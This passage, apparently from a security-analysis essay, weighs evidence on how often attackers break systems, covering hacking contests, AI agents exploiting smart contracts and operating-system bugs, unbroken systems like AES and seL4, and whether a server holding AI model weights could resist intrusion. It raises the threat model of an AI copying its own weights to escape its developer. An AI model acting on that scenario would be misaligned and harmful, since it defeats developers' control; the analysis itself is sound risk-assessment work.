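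The Irish contest in October had a similar success rate. According to Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026), the teams got into 51 of 63 targets (81%). These "targets" are probably attempts, since seven of them were on the Samsung Galaxy S26, all successful. Three of the four attempts on the Google Pixel 10 succeeded.

A failed attempt at a hacking contest doesn't necessarily reflect the team's skill. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) recorded that Ikotas Labs could not get its attack on a Brother printer working in time. Two days later the same team won the contest after breaking into the Pixel.

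News reports usually quote the number of vulnerabilities found without the number of attempts. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) gave the Irish result as 98 unique zero-days. For the 2025 contests, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reported 28, and *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) reported 73 from a contest with 53 scheduled attempts. Vulnerabilities can outnumber attempts because one attack often needs several. *Samsung Galaxy S26 violato due volte al Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes an attack on a lighting controller that used seven. The first 17 attempts at the 2025 Ireland contest all succeeded, but the team with the most eagerly awaited entry, an attack on WhatsApp for a $1 million prize, withdrew it, and the total of 73 does not reflect this.

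All of these success rates overstate how often attackers can break a product, because contestants arrive with exploits they have already built. GSMinfo's *Galaxy S26 зламали сім разів на Pwn2Own* makes this point when it warns readers not to infer too much about their own phones. Suppose that 40 teams study a phone for six months. Five find a way in and register for the contest, and four succeed on stage. The contest success rate is 80%, but only five of the 40 teams, or 12.5%, could break into the phone. The contest measures how reliably a prepared exploit works, and its results omit the 35 teams that found nothing.

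The choice of products has a similar effect. TecnoAndroid lists the iPhone 17 among the main phone targets in Ireland, but every attempt it reports or expects is against the Galaxy or the Pixel. Perhaps nobody could break the iPhone, or anyone who could preferred to sell the exploit elsewhere. KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own : le Pixel 10 et le Galaxy S26 compromis* rightly cautions that prizes and researchers' choices affect the results, and that a product missing from the list of successes has not necessarily withstood comparable tests.

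Even so, the count by product gives some support to the view that a superhuman attacker would get into most things. Contestants in Berlin broke 16 of the 19 products they registered to attack, including widely used business software from large companies. A few skilled teams with a reason to look for flaws were usually enough to break products like these.

### Smart contracts with and without a known flaw

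A study of smart contracts shows most clearly how the choice of sample can determine the answer. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Their code is usually public, and nobody has to approve a transaction, so a flaw can let a stranger take the money directly. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published the results of a project with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They copied real contracts into a simulated blockchain and gave each AI agent an hour to find a flaw and write a working exploit. An attempt counted as a success if the agent finished with at least 0.1 more units of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

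They ran this test on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and on 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerability.

| | Already exploited | No known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts tested | 405 | 2,849 |
| Contracts the agents exploited | 207 | 2 |
| Success rate | 51% | 0.07% |
| AI models used | 10 | 2 |
| Attempts by each model on each contract | 8 | 1 |

The first rate is about 700 times the second. Part of the gap comes from effort, since the agents had up to 80 attempts per contract in the first group and two in the second. But even if success rose in proportion to the number of attempts, which is optimistic, the extra attempts would explain a factor of 40. The remaining factor of about 18 would most obviously come from the difference between the contracts.

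The success rate is the share of contracts that have an exploitable flaw (*v*) multiplied by the share of those flaws that the agents manage to exploit (*d*). Every contract in the first group had a flaw, so *v* was 1 and the test measured *d* alone, at 51%. Nobody knows *v* for the second group, where the test measured only *v* × *d*. If *d* was also 51%, about four of the 2,849 contracts had an exploitable flaw, but if *d* was 5%, about 40 did. The lower figure is plausible because the agents had fewer attempts and because flaws that thieves have already found may be easier to exploit than the rest.

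To check whether memory of old exploits explained the high rate, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The three best models together still exploited 19 of these, or 56%. But the researchers had also excluded exploits that relied on deceiving people or stealing passwords and keys, which raised the rate because the agents could not have reproduced those exploits from code alone.

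The second group went through a much longer series of filters. Users deployed 9,437,874 contracts on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025. Of these, 73,542 followed the usual standard for digital tokens, and people traded about 39,000 of them in September. About 23,500 of those had public source code, and 2,849 of those had at least $1,000 available for trading. Contracts that thieves had emptied before October would tend to fail the last test, so the sample's rate is likely to be lower than the share of contracts that were vulnerable when they first appeared.

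One of the two new flaws was in a function meant to calculate a user's rewards without changing anything. The programmer had left out a keyword, so each call added tokens to the caller's balance. The other flaw let anyone collect fees if a token's creator had not named a recipient. Four days after the agents found it, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A contract with no known flaw on the day of a test can therefore be exploited within days.

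A success rate of 0.07% was just enough to make a profit. Running GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models, once on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, and the exploits were worth $3,694. At $1.22 an attempt, an attacker who doesn't care which contract they exploit can profit even with a very low success rate.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported new tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. It exploited all 12 contracts in an updated set, which attackers had robbed after every tested model's training data ended. This is a large improvement in *d*. They reported no new test on contracts without a known flaw, so it is not clear how far the 0.07% would rise, though even a perfect agent could not push it above *v*.

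They also tested Mythos Preview on ordinary software, again starting from known vulnerabilities. ExploitGym, a test by several universities, contains 898 vulnerabilities in software that includes the Linux kernel and the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model received a description of each vulnerability and had two hours to write a working exploit, with some of the usual defences switched off. It exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 cases (17%), compared with 15 (under 2%) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In ExploitBench, which covers 41 vulnerabilities in the same browser engine, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases (51%).

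The same model thus scored 100%, 51% and 17% on three sets of software in which every item had a vulnerability. A rate measured for AI attackers can also go out of date within months, as the tenfold rise from one model to another shows.

### How far each rate can be trusted

The table compares each rate with what a similarly skilled attacker could achieve against ordinary deployed systems of the same kind. The direction of the bias is a judgement, and in some rows some errors raise the rate while others lower it.

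| Group | Breaks | How targets entered | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST submissions, 2017 to 2023 | 33 of 69 (48%) | Open call for new designs | Too high for established encryption, and includes attacks nobody could carry out |
| ICLR defences, 2018 | 7 of 9 (78%), one of them partial | Accepted by the conference | Probably too high, since these were research prototypes |
| Defences attacked in 2020 | 13 of 13 (100%) | Chosen by the attackers | Too high |
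| Defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* | 12 of 12 (100%) | Chosen by the attackers | Too high |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, by attempt | 36 of 44 (82%) | Contestants brought prepared exploits | Much too high |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, by product | 16 of 19 (84%) | At least one team registered an attack | Too high, though some teams might have succeeded with more time |
| Pwn2Own Ireland 2026 | 51 of 63 (81%) | Contestants brought prepared exploits | Much too high |
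| Smart contracts already exploited | 207 of 405 (51%) | Real attackers had succeeded | Much too high |
| Smart contracts with no known flaw | 2 of 2,849 (0.07%) | Recent, traded and not known to be vulnerable | Too low, since the agents had one attempt each and earlier victims had mostly dropped out |

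## Systems that have not been broken

The lowest break rate in these records is 0.07%, for smart contracts with no known flaw. Critics of the argument from past surprises can name systems whose break rate appears to be zero. Their best examples are the cipher AES, the seL4 operating-system kernel and, until recently, iPhones in Lockdown Mode, though "unbroken" means something different for each.

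### AES

AES protects most web traffic and most encrypted disks. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen published the design in 1998, and NIST chose it in October 2000 after a three-year public competition. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, so finding one by brute force takes up to 2¹²⁸ trials.

In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack that finds an AES-128 key in about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. A machine that made 10¹⁸ trials a second would still need about 3 trillion years. The attacker would also have to get the key's owner to process 2⁸⁸ blocks of data chosen by the attacker, far more than all the world's computers can store. Later refinements have barely reduced the work. Cryptographers call any attack faster than trying every key a break, so by their strictest definition AES has been broken since 2011,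 though nobody could carry out the attack.

A 2009 attack on the version with 256-bit keys takes only about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but it requires the victim to use several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen. Properly written software generates its keys at random, so this situation does not arise.

Attackers have often obtained AES keys without breaking the cipher. In 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered the key to an encrypted Linux disk from 65 milliseconds of measurements. They ran a program on the same machine and timed its memory accesses, which revealed what the encryption software had just looked up. The record of more than 25 years without a break therefore covers the mathematics of AES against attackers who see only its inputs and outputs.

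Those attackers include most of the world's academic cryptographers, for whom a practical attack on AES would make a career. Intelligence agencies don't publish their results, but one of the NSA files published by Der Spiegel called ciphers of this type "difficult to attack cryptanalytically" and said the agency had "only a handful of in-house techniques".

### seL4 and the unmanned helicopter

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia finished a proof, checked by computer, that its 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification says they should. Code that meets this specification cannot contain a buffer overflow. The work took about 20 person-years and uncovered 144 bugs that testing had missed. Nobody appears to have published an exploit against the proven code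 since, although the proof leaves out the hardware and most of the other software on a real machine.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in vehicles in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. It hired a red team, attackers who work for the defender. The team easily took over an ordinary quadcopter at the start, but failed against the rebuilt version. In 2015 the team spent six weeks attacking Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. DARPA gave the attackers the source code and full control of the part of the flight computer that ran the camera. They could crash that part, but they could not break out of it or interfere with the flight. In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and nobody there broke into it either.

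The team's success against the original quadcopter makes these failures more informative, because it shows that the team could take over an ordinary aircraft. But the tests involved only a few teams working for weeks at a time. They also covered only attempts to take control through software, not jamming the radio link or bribing a mechanic.

### Lockdown Mode

Apple announced Lockdown Mode in July 2022 for activists, dissidents, journalists and other high-risk targets (Fortune, 2022). It blocks most kinds of message attachment, restricts the programs that web pages can run and rejects video calls from strangers. These limits make a phone safer because fewer parts of it handle data from an attacker.

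In Apple's latest known statement on Lockdown Mode's record, from March 2026, a spokesperson told reporters that the company was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in that mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Mercenary spyware is spyware that companies sell to governments. The head of Amnesty International's security lab told the same reporters that his team had seen no evidence of such a compromise, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026). In August, after Apple sent an unusually large wave of spyware warnings, Citizen Lab still knew of no successful attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to its *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert*.

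Both headlines go further than Apple did. The company's statement covers one kind of attacker and only the attacks it knows about.

There is some direct evidence that Lockdown Mode works. Engadget's *iPhone Lockdown Mode* reports that phones using it were immune to Blastpass, an exploit that installed the Pegasus spyware through Apple's messaging app in 2023. The FBI also failed to extract data from a Washington Post reporter's iPhone after raiding her home. Schneier on Security's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* quotes a court record that gives Lockdown Mode as the reason, but notes that the FBI may have had other techniques left to try.

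On 3 November 2026 the security company Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had jailbroken with Lockdown Mode switched on. Jailbreaking removes the restrictions a phone's maker built in. The phone's user accepted a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and the jailbreak then survived an update to iOS 27.2. Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2. Calif has not published the details, so outsiders can't check how much the attack depended on the setup.

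BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* notes that the victim has to accept the file, whereas the most dangerous spyware needs no action from the victim. Apple had not responded when BGR published. Apple's March statement could still be true, because Calif is not a spyware company and attacked its own phone. But unless the video is misleading, critics can no longer cite Lockdown Mode as a system that nobody has broken, only as one that nobody is known to have broken to spy on someone.

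### How systems leave the list

A list of unbroken systems written in October 2026 could have included Lockdown Mode, but one written in December probably would not. Every such list shows a perfect record because it excludes any system that has been broken.

Suppose attackers break 10% of the surviving systems every year. About 35 of 100 systems will be left after ten years. Someone who lists only those 35 can cite 350 years of combined service without a break, although attackers will break three or four of them the next year. Counting all 100 systems from the start gives about 65 breaks in about 650 years of service, which is the true rate of 10% a year.

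When some systems are stronger than others, as with NIST's post-quantum candidates, surviving attacks is some evidence of strength. But SIKE, one of those candidates, would have belonged on any list of unbroken systems the day before it was broken.

The remedy is to fix the list of systems in advance and follow every one, which the AES competition makes possible. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael (which became AES), Serpent and Twofish. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of any of them in the 27 years since. Cryptographers had already found serious weaknesses in several of the ten eliminated designs, and they broke one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. The sample of five finalists was not chosen with hindsight, but it is small, and the four that lost have attracted much less attention since.

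Three other cases show how a good record can end.

#### qmail

Daniel J. Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it, and for years people cited qmail as proof that careful programmers could write secure software.

In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported several flaws in qmail that appeared on 64-bit computers with a lot of memory. One arose because qmail stored the length of a piece of data in a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed about 4 billion. If an attacker sent more data than that, the number would wrap around and qmail would write outside the memory it had reserved. Bernstein refused to pay, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail process that receives mail.

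The flaw was still in the code in 2020, when researchers at the security company Qualys rediscovered it while auditing qmail. They found that a different part of the program, which delivers mail to users on the machine, normally ran with no memory limit. They built a reliable exploit for the version distributed by Debian, a popular form of Linux. The exploit needed 8 gigabytes of memory, which many cheap servers had by then, and let a stranger run commands as almost any user except the administrator.

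qmail was nominally unbroken for 23 years. The flaw that ended this record had been public for the last 15 of them, but most people had accepted an argument that it didn't matter. That argument may have been sound for most machines in 2005, but it depended on how administrators set up their computers, and neither the reward nor the program's good reputation was a test of that.

#### The OpenBSD bug

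OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers are known for putting security first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic, describes how the company's own model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD since 1998.

The flaw was in how OpenBSD handled confirmations that data had arrived. A sender numbers the bytes it transmits, and the receiver can confirm that it has, for example, bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender then keeps a list of the gaps, here bytes 11 to 14. OpenBSD checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible, but not the start. This was usually harmless, but the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and an attacker could claim a start about halfway round the dial. OpenBSD's comparisons would then place the start both before the gap and after the last confirmed byte. OpenBSD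 would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could therefore crash it repeatedly, but could not take it over. OpenBSD's slogan is "only two remote holes in the default install", and this bug doesn't change the count because the developers don't regard a crash as a hole. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw allows more than a crash. In 2007 the developers treated another network flaw as a crash until the company that had reported it showed that an attacker could use it to run code. They then counted it as the second hole.

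Carlini and colleagues found the 1998 bug with about 1,000 runs of the model, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen lesser findings. The successful run cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Programmers had been able to read this code for 27 years, and a search this cheap found what they had missed. The bug therefore lasted so long more because of how people had looked than because it was well hidden.

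#### The M5 exploit

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) was much newer, reaching Macs with the M5 chip in late 2025 after five years of development. 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* (2026) explains that MIE builds on the chip company Arm's design, in which the hardware tags each piece of memory. A program must present the matching tag to use a piece, so the hardware should stop an overflow as soon as it runs into the next one.

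According to Calif, one of its researchers found two bugs in macOS on 25 April 2026, with help from Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with MIE switched on. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* later described the bugs, which were both in code that connects to file servers. In the first, the Mac sends a malicious server one kind of request, and the server labels its response as the answer to another kind. The Mac relies on that label and treats a number the attacker chose as a memory address. In the second, the server reports a successful download but sends no data, and the Mac hands over a block of memory it never filled, which still contains whatever the operating system had left there. Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.6.

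Apple's five years and Calif's five days, which news reports compare, were spent on different tasks. Apple was trying to make a whole class of attacks harder on every device, while Calif needed only one route into one version of macOS, starting from an account already on the machine. Calif writes that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof". It also says that the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, and that getting past MIE took human experts. The exploit is therefore good evidence against the view that MIE would stop all memory attacks, but only weak evidence that a machine can discover new attack classes without help.

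### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose that *n* attempts to break a system have all failed, that the attempts were independent, and that each had the same chance *p* of succeeding. The probability of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. After 100 failures the bound is 3% (2.95% if calculated exactly). The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero.

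To get an estimate rather than an upper bound, people often use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, then after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After 100 failures, this is 1/102, or just under 1%.

| Failed attempts | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate for the next attempt |
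|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% |

On Laplace's assumption, a system that has survived 100 attempts to break it has about a 1% chance of being broken by the next one, but the chance that at least one of the next 100 similar attempts succeeds is 100/201, or about 50%. More generally, a system that has survived a certain amount of attack is about as likely as not to survive the same amount again.

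Laplace's starting point is too pessimistic for some systems, because it gives zero probability to the system being one that this kind of attack can never break. Suppose we instead give even odds that the system is unbreakable in this way, and otherwise reason as Laplace did. After 100 failures, the probability that it can be broken at all falls to 1/102, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is only about 1 in 10,000, which is about 100 times lower than Laplace's estimate from the same failures. The proof for seL4 is a reason to prefer the lower estimate, but nobody has a comparable reason for an ordinary web browser.

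The rule of three also sets too low a limit on risk if someone applies it to systems chosen because they survived. The 35 survivors in the earlier example had a combined 350 years of service and no breaks, so the rule would put their yearly risk below 0.9%, when it was 10%.

### Why nobody knows the number of attempts

These formulas require *n*, which nobody can estimate even roughly for most systems. The HACMS tests come closest to a proper count. If the failed attacks on the rebuilt quadcopter, Little Bird and the quadcopter at DEF CON count as three attempts, the upper bound is 63%, so the tests alone show very little. Each attack involved many separate ideas, and counting those would give a much lower bound, but ideas from the same team in the same few weeks are hardly independent. The case for seL4 therefore rests mostly on the proof, and the tests help check that the proof applies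 to a real aircraft.

Attempts that repeat one another add very little to *n*. If ten teams each try the same thing ten times, their 100 failures are closer to ten as evidence, and the upper bound for ten is 26%. Another flaw that Mythos Preview found, in the video program FFmpeg, shows how little repeated attempts can add. FFmpeg handles video for nearly every large service, and researchers have tested it for years by feeding it millions of random files and waiting for a crash. Each frame of a video consists of numbered slices, and FFmpeg used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, which makes the program write outside its memory. Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, so the millionth random file was hardly more likely to reveal the flaw than the first. Carlini and colleagues say that every automated test and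 human reader had missed it for 16 years, though they doubt that anyone could turn it into a working exploit.

The OpenBSD search shows the same problem from the attacker's side. If one run in 1,000 finds the bug, 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. A defender who saw those 100 failures and concluded that the success rate was below 3% would be correct, but an attacker who paid for more runs could still find the bug.

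Some systems survive because nobody wants to attack them. Few people run seL4 on anything a criminal could rob. Lockdown Mode's users are exactly the people whom spyware companies' customers want to watch, but many attacks on them still never happen. MacRumors reports two attacks that the mode is known to have blocked, and spyware written to stop when it detects that the mode is on. Stopping spares the phone's owner, but it adds nothing to *n*, because the attacker never found out whether the attack would have worked. Even five known failures would leave an upper bound of 45% on the success rate.

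An attack does not always test the defense it seems to test. Jamf's *Fake Lockdown Mode* showed that an attacker who already controls a phone can make it appear to be in Lockdown Mode when it is not. A victim might then report that Lockdown Mode had failed, when it had never been on.

### Heavy attack and neglect

A year without a reported break is evidence that a system is secure only if capable attackers kept trying and a success would have become public. AES meets both conditions better than any other system here. Its design is public, thousands of researchers have studied it, and an academic who broke it would publish at once. The remaining doubt is whether an intelligence agency has broken it, since an agency would keep the break secret, as the NSA and IBM did with differential cryptanalysis.

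Lockdown Mode meets the first condition but not the second. In 2022 Apple offered up to $2 million for attacks on it, double the usual reward, according to a notice quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security (2022). Engadget reports that the doubling still applies. But a reward gets a flaw reported only if the finder prefers the reward to what a spyware company would pay. Four years without a known spyware victim therefore show that such attacks are rare or well hidden.

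qmail's reward was public too, but $500 would not pay for the weeks that a serious audit takes, so reputation was the main incentive, and few people seem to have looked again at a flaw that the author had dismissed. OpenBSD's developers did audit their own code, repeatedly and with skill, so neglect is too strong a word for the system as a whole. It may be fair for the handful of lines that contained the bug, which needed two mistakes and an impossible-looking number before anything went wrong.

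Cheap automated search will probably threaten systems that survived through neglect much more than systems that survived sustained attack. The cost of a skilled person's time protected the neglected systems, and much of that protection disappears when 1,000 automated runs cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser, although more than 99% of what it found was still unfixed at the time, so outsiders could not check most of the claims. They describe no attack on the mathematics of AES. People with strong incentives had already searched for one for decades, and another thousand similar searches would add little to the evidence from their failures.

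## Which past systems resemble the target

The break rates in the record range from 0.07% to 100%. Someone who wants to know whether an AI could break into a particular machine has to decide which of these rates, if any, applies to that machine.

A server might hold the weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and an AI trying to escape from its developer might copy its own. The server belongs to several groups of systems, each with a different history of break-ins: it runs Linux, uses AES encryption, sits in a guarded building and belongs to a company whose staff read email. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such groups the reference class problem.

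### Why the data don't settle the group

Suppose attackers broke into 200 of 1,000 Linux servers last year (20%) and 10 of 500 machines whose owners employ a full-time security team (2%). Ten machines, including the one with the weights, belong to both groups. Attackers could have broken into all ten or none of them without changing either total, so we can't calculate the rate for machines in both groups from the two rates alone.

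One remedy is to count only the ten machines themselves, but narrow groups contain few cases. Even if none of the ten had been broken, the 95% upper bound on their break rate would be 26%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave similar advice, which was to use the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. Narrowing further by chip model, city and company name eventually leaves a group of one, with no track record. There is also more than one way to narrow a group. Linux servers with a security team and Linux servers that hold trade secrets are both narrower groups than Linux servers, but neither contains the other.

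Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem also affects people who define probability as a reasonable degree of belief, not only those who define it as a frequency. They still have to decide which facts about the server the belief should rest on. Hájek separated the question of what the server's true probability of a break-in is from the question of which probability someone should act on. He thought the first question dissolves once people accept that a probability is always relative to some description, so that the server has one probability as a Linux machine and another as a guarded machine. He conceded that the question of which one to act on remains.

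*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a later reply in this debate, argues that the problem becomes easier for someone who makes many predictions at once. An insurer covering 10,000 servers could check whether about 5% of those it gave a 5% chance of compromise were in fact compromised, repeat the check within every subgroup it can define, and correct its ratings. The paper accepts that such statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, which is what a company with one server full of model weights faces.

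### What each group would suggest

| Group | What the record shows | How the server differs |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer software | Contestants broke 16 of 19 products in Berlin in 2026 | It can run much less software, and strangers cannot practise on a copy |
| Single-purpose devices | No overall count, with failures and successes | It has general-purpose processors and needs frequent updates |
| Established ciphers | No practical attack on the five AES finalists in 27 years | It uses a cipher but consists mostly of other things |
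| Formally verified components | No published exploit against seL4's proven code | Most of its software has no proof |
| Whole organisations | Testers have often got in, but nobody has a good count | Its owner may be better or worse defended than those tested |

The names of these groups are a poor guide to how well the systems in them resist attack. A lighting controller and a helicopter's flight computer are both single-purpose devices, but contestants broke into the lighting controller at Pwn2Own, while DARPA's attackers could not take over the flight computer. "Cryptographic algorithm" likewise covers both the AES finalists and NIST's post-quantum submissions, and attackers broke 48% of the latter.

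The server belongs to the fifth group but also contains members of the first four. A thief who wants the weights doesn't have to break AES, but can wait for the server to decrypt them to run the model. The record of AES is therefore the right one for estimating whether a stolen encrypted backup is safe, but not whether the weights on the server are. The closest group for estimating that is whole organisations, which has the worst data.

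### Features that should decide

Matching systems by the features that let attackers in makes more sense than matching them by name. The most important feature is what input the attacker controls. Every software exploit described so far began with something the target accepted, such as an overlong password, a PDF or a file server's mislabelled reply. A machine that drops everything except short messages in one fixed format, from senders who hold a secret key, gives an attacker very little input to exploit. A machine that has to inspect whatever arrives from the internet cannot be so strict, but its designers can limit the damage by letting it send only fixed messages to the rest of the system.

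The same weights can be stored or run in very different systems. A backup disk in a safe accepts no input. A server that answers the public's questions processes text from millions of strangers. If the AI is the attacker, a server on which it writes and runs its own programs is already running the attacker's code. That server therefore meets a condition for Rowhammer that many embedded devices do not.

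The amount of code that this input can reach matters too. If there were one exploitable flaw in every 100,000 lines (an invented figure), the 8,700 lines of seL4 would have about a 1 in 12 chance of containing at least one. The Linux kernel, at around 40 million lines, would contain about 400. Any one machine uses only a fraction of that code, and an attacker can reach even less, so the count should include only exposed code.

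An attacker who can deceive people may not need a flaw in the code. Someone who persuades an administrator to hand over a password can log in to a server even if its software is perfect. Tests that leave out deception, as the smart-contract study did, don't measure this risk. Deception matters most where one employee can release the weights alone, and less where several people in different teams have to agree.

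What counts as a break also depends on the attacker's goal. The channel in Guri's air-gap experiment carried up to 100 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a short password would take about a second, but leaking a terabyte of model weights would take roughly 2,500 years. Limiting how much data can leave a server therefore makes the weights much harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an intruder from sabotaging the model or using it where it is.

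### How the unit changes the answer

A break rate for components can look very different from the rate for the system they form. Suppose that a server has 50 components, that each independently has a 1% chance of falling to a given attacker, and that any one of them is enough to take over the whole. The server survives only if all 50 hold, so the chance that it falls is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If a company has ten such servers and again any one is enough, the chance is about 99%. All three figures describe the same equipment and attacker. To keep the risk for one server below 1%, each component's risk would have to be below about 0.02%.

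Component failures aren't independent when the components share code. If all 50 use the same library and the only way into any of them is a flaw in that library, an attacker who can compromise one can compromise all of them, and the server's risk is 1%. If no two components are ever vulnerable at once, the 1% risks add up to 50%. Without knowing how the failures overlap, we can only say that the server's risk is between 1% and 50%.

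Differences between attackers also make successes against different components correlated. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a 10% chance against each component, and the other nine have no chance. The average is still 1% per component, but a randomly chosen attacker now takes over the server only about 10% of the time. The capable attacker succeeds 99.5% of the time, so the average understates the risk for someone who expects to face that attacker.

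The assumption that breaching any one component suffices fails when defences are layered. If an attacker who gets past the 50 outer components must still breach an inner barrier, and succeeds 10% of the time, the overall risk drops from 39% to about 4%. With three flight computers that vote on every command, an attacker must compromise two. If each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the risk is about 0.03%. But if all three run the same program, a single flaw may compromise them all, which raises the risk back to about 1%.

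### Flaws at the edge of a proof

Formally verified systems show how much safer one part of a system can be than the whole. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are designed to keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers, and IronFleet and Verdi are also designed to keep working when a machine crashes. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly, and the developers of all three systems had proved that their code followed them.

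Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the unproven code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that check the proofs. The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

One bug in Verdi let a user hide a second command inside the name of the requested item. After one such request, the server answered later requests with the wrong data. The proof did not rule out this bug because it assumed that the connecting code would pass each request on correctly.

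A specification can also leave out something users expect. IronFleet's server ignored duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

The worst failure was in the tool that ran IronFleet's proof checker. The tool stopped reading the checker's output before the line that would have reported a crash, so when the checker crashed, the tool approved any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The checker did crash, because it came packaged with incompatible libraries.

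Fonseca and colleagues list a user's input as the trigger for only two of the 16 bugs. Most of the others needed a fault such as a lost or duplicated message or a crashed machine. An attacker on the network could cause some of these faults deliberately, but not all 16 bugs were ways for an outsider to break in.

The researchers also looked at a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unproven systems were much larger, did much more and had many users to report problems. The location of the bugs is better evidence. Proof seems to have removed the bugs from the part it covered, so the natural place to attack is the boundary of that part.

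Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports a similar pattern in cryptography. It covers flaws in libcrux, a library with machine-checked proofs for much of its code, and in the related library hpke-rs. Two of these flaws were outside the mathematics of the ciphers. On ARM processors that lack an instruction libcrux uses, the library gave incorrect results because its unproven substitute for that instruction was wrong. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter that numbered encrypted messages could return to zero after about 4 billion of them, and reusing a number with the same key can expose what the messages say.

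A proof about one component of the server is evidence only about attacks on that component. A verified kernel would rule out many ways of taking over the machine, but it would not change the break rates of the program that loads the weights or the company's login system.

### Weapon systems tested as wholes

The US military has tested complete systems, including the people who operate them. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 on weapons still under development. Testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could have stopped a weapon from working as intended. In one case, two testers gained initial access in an hour and full control within a day.

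Most of the methods were simple and required no new attack class. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Others looked up default passwords on the internet, which worked because nobody had changed them when installing the software. On one system, developers had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found by an earlier test, and the new team used the remaining ones to take control.

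Operators often failed to notice the test attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. In a third test, the alarm detected the intruders, but its users had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

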